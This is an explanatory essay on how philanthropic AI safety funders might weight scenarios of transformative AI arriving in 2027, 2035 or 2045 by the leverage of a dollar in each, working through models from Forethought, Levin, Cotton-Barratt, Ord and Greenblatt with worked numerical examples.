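# Weighting AI arrival scenarios by how much safety money can achieve in each

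## Scenario probability, leverage and the weighted distribution

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Philanthropists pay for a large part of it. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 statement by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and field-building, and a total on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The best use of this money depends on when these systems will arrive, which funders don't know.

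Those systems are usually called transformative AI. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser gives the grantmaker's definition as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord used a threshold closer to the decisions a funder faces: AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. He treats that point as the deadline for alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

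If such AI arrives in 2028, a funder can still pay for policy work inside the leading AI companies, which can produce results within a year or two, or for detailed plans to reduce risk with existing techniques. A new research field takes something like a decade to build and would come too late. If such AI arrives in 2045, the field has time to mature, and so do other slow investments. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists several as better suited to late arrival, including outreach to high-school and college students, support for candidates in junior political offices who may later hold senior ones, and a safety research community in China.

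### Timelines and arrival scenarios

In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. "Short" timelines put most of the probability on early dates, and "long" timelines put most of it on late ones. The milestone matters as much as the date. Forethought's milestone is the full automation of AI research and development. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, would rather date the period when people make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may fall years before or after any technical threshold. Forecasters also disagree widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, while Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038.

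A single date is a poor summary of such a distribution. A funder who gives even odds to 2028 and 2045 and plans for the average will prepare for the middle of the 2030s, when the funder doesn't expect AI to arrive. In a less extreme example from Levin, a student can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more valuable. If transformative AI comes exactly at the end of 2033, the two options are equally valuable, because seven ordinary years equal five improved ones (5 × 1.4 = 7). When Levin replaces the single date with a probability for each four-year period, the degree is slightly better.

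The practical remedy is to cut the distribution into a few arrival scenarios, each consisting of a date or range of dates together with what the world would be like then. Forethought uses three:

- **2027.** An American company that already leads the field probably gets there first, in a world much like today's. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, is probably fast.
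- **2035.** Governments and firms have had most of a decade to get used to AI, and there is a substantial chance that China leads.
- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower, and the safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and to gather money.

### The weighting formula

Probability alone does not settle where money should go, because a dollar may achieve far more in one scenario than in another. Leverage is the expected good that one more unit of money or work would do, given that a particular arrival scenario is the true one. Write p(i) for the probability of scenario i and L(i) for the leverage of a dollar that a funder spends well for that scenario. Then:

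weight on scenario i = p(i) × L(i) ÷ (p(1) × L(1) + p(2) × L(2) + … + p(n) × L(n))

The division only rescales the products so that they sum to 100%. The result is a leverage-weighted distribution. Levin has built one from an actual forecast.

In an invented example, a funder thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and believes a dollar would do three times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. If leverage is set at 1 for late arrival, it is 3 for early arrival. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late arrival. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.6, gives early arrival a weight of about 56% and late arrival about 44%, even though early arrival is less likely.

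The same calculation is quicker in odds. The funder starts with odds of 3 to 7 on early arrival, multiplies them by the leverage ratio of 3, and gets 9 to 7. Early arrival has the larger weight whenever the leverage ratio is above 7/3, or about 2.3. If safety work were ten times as useful in both scenarios, the weights would not change, so a funder can use the formula without knowing the absolute amount of good a dollar does. But the funder does need to estimate the ratio, and changing it from 3 to one half would cut the weight on early arrival from 56% to about 18%.

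Few grants are useful in only one scenario. To score a grant, the funder estimates how much good each dollar would do in each scenario, as a fraction of the good a well-spent dollar would do there, and averages those fractions using the scenario weights. Suppose the weights are 0.56 for early arrival and 0.44 for late, and that policy work inside AI companies achieves all of that good if AI comes early and 40% of it if AI comes late. The score is 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. A grant to found a research field, if it achieves none of that good by the early date and all of it by the late one, scores 0.44. A grant's score therefore depends heavily on how useful work aimed at one date would be if AI arrived at another. Forethought acknowledges that research aimed at early arrival also trains people who can turn to other problems if AI comes late, but adds that funders cannot always postpone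 the slow projects without loss.

### What leverage consists of

Leverage depends on how much a dollar changes the chance of success and on how much success is worth. Forethought's main conceptual point is that the value of success also varies with AI's arrival date. People who compare arrival dates often consider only the first factor.

Let S be the chance that humans avoid a takeover by AI systems, and V the value of the future if they do. Counting a future under AI control as worth nothing, for simplicity, the expected value of the future is S × V, the area of a rectangle. A grant can widen the rectangle or make it taller, and for small changes the gain is roughly:

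(change in S) × V + S × (change in V)

The left-hand term is takeover impact, the good done by lowering the chance that AI systems seize control. The right-hand term is trajectory impact, the good done by improving a future without an AI takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

The arrival date affects the two terms differently. Suppose a takeover-free future is worth one and a half times as much if AI arrives late, because institutions have had longer to prepare. A dollar spent on preventing takeover must then reduce the risk by one and a half times as much in the early scenario as in the late one to do equal good. Now suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. A project that would make any takeover-free future 1% better has an expected gain of 0.5% of the value of such a future in the early scenario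 and 0.9% in the late one. High takeover risk therefore makes work on what comes afterwards less likely to matter, even as it makes work against takeover more urgent.

The change in the chance of success per dollar has parts of its own, for which most writers borrow a scheme from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the formal version, as three ratios:

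- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The scheme was designed to compare problems such as malaria and factory farming, but it works equally well for arrival dates if "make AI safe by 2028" and "make AI safe by 2045" are treated as separate problems.

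Neglectedness here means how few resources others will have put in by the time a solution is needed. If the world will have spent $2 billion on safety by an early date and $20 billion by a late one, an extra $10 million is a 0.5% increase in the first case and a 0.05% increase in the second. Most of the total may lie in the future, which makes it hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, acknowledges in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that it has no general method for problems that will attract much more effort later.

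Tractability is how much a given proportional increase in resources improves the chance of success. 80,000 Hours measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Expecting AI soon raises tractability because funders know which companies will probably build it and by what methods, but lowers it because they have little time to turn money into trained researchers. A short deadline can easily be counted twice, because it limits both total spending, which belongs under neglectedness, and what any spending can accomplish, which belongs under tractability.

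MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder use "leverage" differently. In their alternative framework, described on the EA Forum, it means how existing work on a problem changes the value of additional work, which is close to what neglectedness means above.

### Budgets, spending dates and people

The weights describe the value of the next dollar, so a 56% weight on early arrival does not mean that a funder should spend 56% of the budget on it. In the example above, a dollar aimed at early arrival has an expected value of 0.9 and a dollar aimed at late arrival 0.7. If each project serves one date only, the next dollar should therefore go entirely to early arrival. Leverage there falls as the best early projects get funded. When it has dropped from 3 to about 2.3, the two expected values are equal and the funder has no reason to prefer either. How much money that takes depends on how quickly returns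 diminish and on what other funders have already paid for.

Levin compares the weights with the safety field's whole allocation and suspects that the field is not far off. The comparison is sound if each doubling of spending buys the same further gain and leverage is estimated as if the scenarios had equal funding. The best split of the whole budget then matches the weights. Without those conditions, the two can differ considerably.

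The word "early" can also cause confusion, because it can describe either the spending or the arrival of AI. Cotton-Barratt (2015) separates the two in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asking both when people should do each kind of work and which risks they should aim at. Ord had already discussed the timing of work in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so specific research done long in advance may address the wrong problem. Reasons to start soon include growth, since an hour spent recruiting people now may yield many hours of work later, and serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before the next can begin.

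A grant this year for student outreach is early spending aimed at late arrival. Money that a funder holds back in 2026 to buy AI research labour just before a takeoff in 2028 is delayed spending aimed at early arrival. The 2026 post *we need unhobbled donors* urges individual donors to give quickly and with few institutional constraints, partly because AI may arrive before new funders are ready. It also argues that talent and institutional credibility take years to develop, which would be a reason to give now even if AI were decades away.

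Money and labour can also have different leverage in the same scenario. An experienced researcher can start on an urgent problem tomorrow, but a large donation must first pass through grantmakers, organisations and hiring rounds. Forethought therefore finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers should concentrate on short timelines, but thinks funders should look further ahead, since it is hard to see how tens of billions of dollars could do much good in a year or two. Coefficient Giving already names staff time as the main limit on what it can do. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from inside the organisation, each grantmaker it fails to hire usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. Levin's example of the master's degree concerns a career, so a funder cannot adopt its conclusion without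 checking whether it also holds for money.

### Three positions

Levin gives more weight to early arrival, drawing on arguments by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety laboratory Redwood Research that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and that those who have can aim their work more precisely. Cotton-Barratt tentatively reached the same view from simple models in 2015. Forethought gives more weight to later arrival when it comes to funding. It advises funders who want to prevent takeover to concentrate on dates near 2035, and tentatively suggests dates such as 2045 for work on how good the future will be if takeover is avoided. Ord would spread the effort, and told Wiblin that governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. Coefficient Giving similarly spreads its grants, with one team planning for arrival within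 the next few years and others hedging across dates.

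## Why a shorter time to prepare can raise the value of a dollar

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report, written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares safety work aimed at two periods. "Soon" means that roughly human-level general AI arrives within twenty years, by about 2035, and "later" means that it arrives in the five decades after that. The report leaves out dates beyond those seventy years because present work probably matters less for them. Almost everyone at the time thought later arrival much more likely. But only people working now can help if AI comes soon, while later arrival would leave time for many more people, in a richer world, to work on the problem, and an extra year of work tends to achieve less when more work is done in total.

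A reader commenting on Ord's essay on the timing of labour had made a similar point in July 2014. The reader considered a case where AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and a lot of safety research will happen after year 20. People working today will have done a larger share of the total research if AI arrives in 10 years. Cotton-Barratt added a way to weigh that larger share against the lower probability of early arrival.

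### Returns when nobody knows how hard the problem is

The comparison needs a rule for how much less a dollar achieves as total spending grows. Cotton-Barratt proposed one in an earlier essay on problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows, even to the nearest power of ten, how much work a solution will take.

Suppose that such a problem has a difficulty D. Work achieves nothing until the total reaches D, and at that point it solves the whole problem. A funder who knows very little about D should not give any tenfold range, from X to 10X, more than about a 30% chance of containing it. The simplest way to model this ignorance is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest one y, and to spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten between them. Then:

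chance that a total of z is enough = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

If x is $10 million and y is $100 billion, they are four powers of ten apart, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from $100 million to $1 billion raises the chance from 25% to 50%. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds another 25 points but costs ten times as much, so the average dollar achieves a tenth as much.

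One more dollar changes the outcome only if D lies just above what everyone else will have spent. Under this distribution, the chance of that is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). For a problem with a deadline, the relevant total is r, the amount spent by the deadline, because money that other people spend next year counts towards D just as much as money they spent last year. The value of an extra dollar is therefore proportional to 1/r. A further $10 million adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success if the world will have spent $1 billion by the deadline, but only about 0.011 points if it will have spent $10 billion.

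The term ln(y/x), which describes how wide the range of possible difficulties is, has a modest effect on the value of a dollar. If one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and another's only three, the value of a dollar differs by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt therefore leaves the term out of the simple version of the 2015 models. In an essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt calls this fortunate, since estimating how much more work a problem needs involves more guesswork than estimating how neglected it is.

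AI safety consists of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that the rule carries over to whole fields. Suppose a field has about as many problems of difficulty near 100 as near 10, and the harder ones are on average no more valuable. Solving all those near 100 then takes about ten times the resources of solving all those near 10, for about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in resources again brings an equal gain, provided that no single discovery is worth far more than the others.

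In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends logarithmic returns as a first approximation for research fields. Returns have declined in drug development, where Scannell reports that the number of new drugs the US regulator approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That would fit a logarithm if cumulative spending also grew about a hundredfold. If it grew less, returns fell faster than a logarithm implies. The decline stopped around 2010, when approvals per dollar rose slightly, though each new drug suited fewer patients.

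### The first model: direct work

Let S stand for the safety problem if AI comes soon and L for the problem if it comes later. The value v of an extra unit of work on either problem is the probability p of having to face it, multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, m is proportional to n/r, where n measures how well today's work fits the problem. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

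v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

- **p(S) and p(L)** are the probabilities that AI arrives soon and that it arrives later.
- **n(S) and n(L)** are the usefulness of a unit of work today on each problem, relative to a unit of work that people do when AI is close.
- **r(S) and r(L)** are the total relevant resources that each problem will have received by its deadline, if it is the one people face. Later stands above soon in this ratio because a larger total lowers the value of the next unit.

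The n terms account for nearsightedness. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong problem or duplicate what mainstream AI researchers would have done anyway. Work aimed at a nearer date should lose less of its value. For example, if today's research keeps 10% of its value if AI arrives later and 15% if it arrives soon, n(S)/n(L) is 1.5.

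Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. Eight gave a probability ratio after discussing it, and each of the other ratios has five estimates, made without discussion. The last row belongs to the second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of soon against later arrival | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
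| n(S)/n(L) | Fit of today's work to each problem | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total resources by each deadline | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done on each problem so far | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though soon arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

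The range around that figure is wide. Multiplying the three lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes later work eight times as valuable. Multiplying the three highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or about 150 in favour of early arrival. Probably nobody held all three lowest or all three highest views, so a less extreme test is to replace one median at a time. The result is about 2.6 with the lowest probability estimate and 1.1 with the lowest estimate for nearsightedness. Only the lowest resource ratio, 1.4, reverses the conclusion, by reducing the result to about 0.46. The case for early arrival in this model therefore depends mainly on the belief that far more work will have gone into the problem by a late deadline than by an early one.

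Someone who holds that belief can still easily miscalculate the ratio. Because the value of a dollar depends on 1/r, an uncertain funder should average 1/r across the possibilities. Averaging r and then inverting it gives too little weight to the possibility that hardly anyone will have worked on the problem. Suppose total spending by the early deadline is equally likely to be $10 million or $100 million. The average is $55 million, but an extra dollar has the same expected value as it would if the total were certain to be about $18 million.

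### The second model: work that makes the field grow

The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, and Ord thought each early hour of recruiting could lead to perhaps a hundred later hours of work, until most of the people who are easy to reach have joined. By comparison, money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Course-setting, which means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it, is also more valuable the earlier it happens, because more of the effort still lies ahead. Ord guessed that labour spent on growth or course-setting could be worth ten times as much now as later.

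When Ord wrote, a survey of experts had put the median date for human-level AI at 2040. He concluded that people should mostly build general capacity in the coming decade and leave research on specific risks until afterwards. He thought early research was worth doing mainly for its side effects, such as showing whether a risk was credible or giving the subject academic standing.

Cotton-Barratt's second model takes the growth effect to its limit. Let h be all the work done on a problem so far, and suppose that this total grows exponentially until the deadline, driven entirely by the attention and work the problem has already received. If someone raises h by 1% today, the total will still be 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that is. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in the total always adds the same amount to the chance of success. The length of the wait therefore cancels out, and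 what remains is how large a percentage one extra unit is, which is proportional to 1/h:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median estimate for h(L)/h(S) is 3, meaning that the later problem had received three times as much work by 2015. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the sooner one. The extreme estimates run from 0.17 to 17.

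Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth probably lies between them. The first ignores growth, so it undervalues work that will have decades to attract more work. The second exaggerates growth, since real fields level off and depend on outside events. It also assumes that work on one problem doesn't stimulate work on the other, which could bias the answer either way. The geometric mean of 3.3 and 0.66 is about 1.5, and the report similarly concludes that there is a weak case for more attention to AI arriving soon, and good reason to think that neither period beats the other by several orders of magnitude. A very good opportunity in one period should then often beat an ordinary one in the other.

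The true advantage of early arrival could also fall outside the range between the two results. In the cost-effectiveness essay, Cotton-Barratt points out that extra spending may attract other funders, or may cause them to give less because the best opportunities have already been funded. If they give less, and have more time to adjust before a late deadline, the advantage could be larger than 3.3.

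Much therefore depends on what makes the field grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If total safety resources grew at that rate, the total by 2045 would be about 6 to 56 times the total by 2027. Growth that would happen anyway makes early arrival more neglected, as in the first model. If today's spending causes the growth, the same figures are a reason to aim spending at 2045. The 3.3 does not apply to a choice between 2027 and 2035, which both fall in the report's "soon" period, because the total would grow only about two- to sixfold over those eight years.

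Neither model includes serial depth. Both treat $100 million spent in one year as equal to $10 million a year for ten years. If safety research has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, then a short deadline makes money less useful in a way that 1/r does not capture. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, and noted that examples from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. On that evidence, serial depth would matter a lot for a deadline in two years and much less for one in fifteen.

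### If returns are not logarithmic

The logarithm does much of the work in both models, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. A more general rule lets the value of an extra dollar fall in proportion to r to the power −η, where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1. The first model then becomes:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]^η

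With the same medians, the result is about 1.0 at η = 0.5 and about 10 at η = 1.5. Soon arrival has the advantage when η is above roughly 0.48.

For a funder, η describes how quickly the supply of opportunities grows as standards fall. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, derives the connection. Suppose a funder pays for the most cost-effective projects first, and the total funding that projects above a given standard can use follows a power law. If halving the standard doubles that total, returns are logarithmic. If halving it quadruples the total, η is 0.5, because the funder can spend much more before project quality drops significantly.

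According to the same post, Coefficient Giving treats returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes. At 0.375 the first model would give about 0.8, which slightly favours later arrival. Returns should diminish more slowly for health programmes that can repeat the same treatment in another district than for research, so the lower figure probably doesn't transfer to safety work. Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, still preferred the earlier model for the difficulty of making important breakthroughs, but allowed that opportunities to *fund* research might be different, because a funder who advertises money will find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

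Returns can also diminish more slowly when a field begins to run out of problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among those still unsolved. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of the next unit. In the simulation, that value falls only by a factor of about 1.4, which corresponds to an η of just under 0.5. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, close to the 2 that logarithmic returns would give. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect is common, because work in most fields raises more questions than it answers.

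A more serious failure occurs when funders know that some minimum amount of work is required. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part of difficulty 1,000 and another part of unknown difficulty. Spending that stops at 900 achieves nothing, so being the only funder is no advantage. If making AI safe requires such a minimum, the success curve is S-shaped, and a dollar for the early scenario may be worth very little when the deadline comes before the work reaches that minimum.

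### The next dollar and the whole budget

The ratio of 3.3 applies only to the next unit of work. To divide the whole budget, suppose that scenario i has probability p(i), that success in it is worth V(i), and that returns are logarithmic, with an equally wide range of possible difficulties in every scenario. A dollar spent on scenario i is then worth p(i) × V(i) ÷ r(i), up to a constant factor. The best division of a fixed total makes this value equal across scenarios, so each r(i) must be proportional to p(i) × V(i).

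Suppose a field will spend $10 billion in total, early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival an 80% chance, and success is equally valuable in both. The best split is $2 billion for early arrival and $8 billion for late. If the field currently plans to spend $0.5 billion and $9.5 billion, dividing each probability by the planned spending in billions gives the relative value of another dollar, which is 0.4 for early arrival and about 0.084 for late. The early dollar does almost five times as much good, so the field should move money to early arrival until its total reaches $2 billion, where both values are 0.1. Early arrival still gets only a fifth of the budget, and its share would drop to about 14% if success were worth one and a half times as much in the late scenario.

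The shares also depend on η. In general, r(i) is proportional to (p(i) × V(i))^(1/η). With probabilities of 20% and 80% and equal values, the best early share is about 6% at η = 0.5 and about 28% at η = 1.5.

These splits assume that the field can assign every dollar to either scenario. In practice, some of the $10 billion will come too late to help with early arrival. Suppose the field will spend $2.5 billion before the early date and the remaining $7.5 billion only if AI has not yet arrived. The best total for early arrival is still $2 billion, but it must come out of the first $2.5 billion. The field should therefore spend 80% of its near-term money on a scenario with a 20% chance of happening, and rely on later money for most of the late scenario's share. If the later $7.5 billion never appears, that plan spends far too much on early arrival, which should get only $0.5 billion of the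 $2.5 billion.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that the field was putting too little into preparing for early arrival, partly because people dislike looking foolish. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance that AI comes soon will very probably seem, in hindsight, to have wasted them. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people find close and concrete dangers easier to care about, which would draw more spending to early arrival, but judged the fear of looking foolish somewhat stronger. That fear should weaken as forecasters come to treat early arrival as likely.

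## The case for favouring early arrival

In a March 2026 essay, Ord urged people to plan for a broad range of arrival dates instead of betting on an early or a late one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied that he accepted the broad range but still thought most people should work on early scenarios, because early arrival is fairly likely and work aimed at it does more good.

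Greenblatt's milestone is the full automation of AI research and development. In the reply, he gave it about a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, or by about September 2028 and March 2031. He thinks deferring more to other experts would make little difference, because it would move his median later but also raise the probability he gives to the very earliest dates. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April, Greenblatt (2026) put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from his earlier estimate of about 15%. He warned that these guesses are unstable.

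The extra leverage the argument needs depends on which years count as early. On the March figures, the next five years and all later dates are equally likely, so any advantage in leverage gives the next five years more weight. To outweigh all later dates, the next two and a half years would need more than three times as much leverage. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so on his estimate leverage in those years would have to be more than four times what it is later. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore agree about leverage and still weight the scenarios differently.

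### Why work aimed at an early date might achieve more

Greenblatt's first reason is neglectedness. Levin's summary of it in *Timelines to what?* goes a little further than Cotton-Barratt's models by adding that if AI arrives late, work already under way will have had time to succeed, so less of the problem might be left to solve.

Early scenarios are also easier to target, because less will have changed. Funders probably know which politicians would be in office, as well as the likely companies and methods. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* considers a late arrival that follows a long slump in AI or relies on something other than today's language models. How to prepare for that now is much less clear. Forethought's note on leverage, which otherwise argues against favouring early arrival, adds that many safety researchers work at or with the leading companies. Their proposals are more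 likely to be adopted while those companies are in front than after a government or a Chinese developer has taken the lead.

An older forecast suggests that such knowledge goes out of date quickly. In late 2022 Siméon Campos, whose post on governance strategies Delaney cites, was 85% confident that any artificial general intelligence built before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it. That still looks sound. But his ranking of likely builders put OpenAI and DeepMind first and did not list Anthropic. Within four years Anthropic had become one of the leading developers, and a funder relying on the ranking would have missed it.

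Greenblatt also expects people to reason better about a close deadline, because they think in "near mode", about particular systems and decisions instead of abstractions. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it, and it overlaps with the targeting argument, since someone who knows which company's model matters is already thinking concretely. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected.

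The remaining reason is that early scenarios are riskier. Greenblatt thinks this gives most kinds of work more leverage, though he says that depends on his views about the level of risk. He adds that work aimed at early scenarios generally stays useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late scenarios does if AI comes early.

The counterargument he takes most seriously is about trajectory impact, the value of improving futures without a takeover. If a large share of effort should go to this work, and if it has more leverage when AI comes late, the case for favouring early arrival is considerably weaker. He doubts both claims but is very uncertain about them. His advice is also meant for people, or at least most of the available talent, and he does not extend it to money.

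### If the overall risk is low

Delaney gives another reason to favour early arrival, called "firefighting". If a funder thinks AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, most of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. In Delaney's illustration, the median catastrophe happens in a world where AI arrives at the 20th percentile of the timeline, earlier than in four-fifths of the possibilities.

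If half of the total risk lies in the earliest fifth of the timeline, arrival in that fifth must be four times as dangerous, on average, as later arrival. For example, the risk of catastrophe could be 20% for early arrival and 5% for later arrival. Each part then contributes 4 percentage points (0.2 × 20% and 0.8 × 5%) to a total risk of 8%.

A pessimist cannot reach the same conclusion. Even if early arrival meant certain catastrophe, the earliest fifth of the timeline could contribute only 20 percentage points of risk, which is at most a quarter of the total for someone who puts the total at 80%. Half of the risk can lie in the earliest fifth only if the total is 40% or less. Delaney notes that people who expect catastrophe may have reason to focus on late-arrival scenarios instead, because success may be possible only in those.

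Weighting each scenario by its share of the risk is right only if a dollar removes the same proportion of the risk in each. In the example above, if the short deadline halves the proportion of early-arrival risk that a dollar can remove, the weight on early arrival falls from a half to a third.

Delaney weighs these arguments against those for later dates, finds the early case slightly stronger, and suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. That is a moderate shift. The 30th percentile falls in early 2029 on Greenblatt's March figures and in about 2033 on Ord's.

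### Decision importance, adjusted for leverage

Levin quantifies the case for favouring early arrival with a "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage" (DIAL) distribution. It starts from the dates of the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others around the time AI first poses a serious risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and expand civilisation.

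In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough division of decision importance: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. These weights fall later than his forecast for AI itself, since he gives full automation of AI research more than a 25% chance of happening before 2029.

Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. The period before 2029 gets a multiplier of 3, because work on it is more neglected and easier to target. The two middle periods get 1, and the period after 2036 gets one third. Dividing each result by the total, 103.3, makes the shares add up to 100% again.

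| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Before the adjustment, the period after 2036 has the largest share. With the adjustment, it has the smallest, and the years before 2029 have more than three times as much. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the midpoint moves from about the end of 2034 to early 2030.

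Levin's multipliers imply that work has nine times as much leverage if AI arrives before 2029 as it does if AI arrives after 2036. That ratio lies between the two implied by the median estimates in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report, which are 15 for direct work (1.5 × 10) and 3 for work that makes the field grow. The agreement is only loose, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ran to about 2035 and so included three of Levin's four periods.

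### How the verdict on the master's degree changes

Levin gives the example of a student choosing between a policy job and a two-year master's degree. The two options tied when the comparison used a single AI arrival date, and the degree came out slightly ahead when each possible arrival period was given a probability. Levin assumes that the degree stops helping after 2036.

When Levin replaces the probability of AI's arrival with decision importance, the degree is more clearly the better choice. In a simple version of the calculation, someone who takes the job works through all the years up to 2036, which carry 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. Someone who takes the degree misses the 15 points before 2029 but is 40% more effective for the other 45, which gives 1.4 × 45 = 63. The calculation leaves out the period after 2036 because the two options are equal then.

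With the leverage multipliers, the years before 2029 count for 45 points instead of 15. This raises the job's score to 90, while the degree's stays at 63. The student should now skip the degree and take the job, which in Levin's image means arriving at the fire immediately with a weaker hose.

The job can be better even with a multiplier below 3. In the simple calculation, the options tie when the multiplier for the years before 2029 is 1.2, since 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63. The threshold is higher if some of that period's importance falls before the student enrols. If a third of it falls before January 2027, the job is better only when the multiplier exceeds 1.8.

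### Where the multipliers could be wrong

Levin took the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin calls this a crude reuse of the answers and accepts that the numbers may be completely wrong, but argues that the case for higher ratios is about as good as the case for lower ones. This makes the multipliers a reasonable placeholder, but not evidence that the true ratio is close to 3.

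The answers are also two years old. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to technical safety, security and field-building have grown about sixfold since then, and people now have much less time to turn money into useful work before 2029. Both changes could have lowered the early multiplier, but it could also have risen if funders now expect much larger sums to arrive in the 2030s.

This argument is closer to one group's considered view than to agreement among several, because its sources are connected. Levin's post appeared on Coefficient Giving's Substack, uses Greenblatt's timeline and his division of decision importance, and takes its multipliers from the funder's own survey. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, where Greenblatt works. These connections do not make the argument wrong.

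Another difficulty is that "decision importance" may already include some leverage. A decision can be important because a great deal depends on it or because people have a good chance of changing it. Levin introduces the idea by asking what people can do to shape the outcome, which suggests the second sense, but then multiplies by leverage, which requires the first. If Greenblatt had already raised the early share by half because early action is more effective, the remaining multiplier should be 2 instead of 3, and the adjusted share before 2029 would fall from 44% to about 34%.

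Levin also describes the multipliers as applying to "worlds", meaning arrival scenarios, but uses them on periods in which people make decisions. The two can differ, because a law passed in 2028 may still be one of the decisions that matter most even if AI arrives in 2040. The arguments from neglectedness and targeting apply to that law, because only people already at work by 2028 can influence it and they know which politicians are involved. The argument from risk doesn't apply, because the vote won't take place during a dangerous takeoff. Levin's multipliers rest on neglectedness and targeting, so they suit decision periods better than Greenblatt's full list would. But the 44% is not the weight on AI *arriving* before 2029, and a funder who needs that weight has to start from the probability of arrival.

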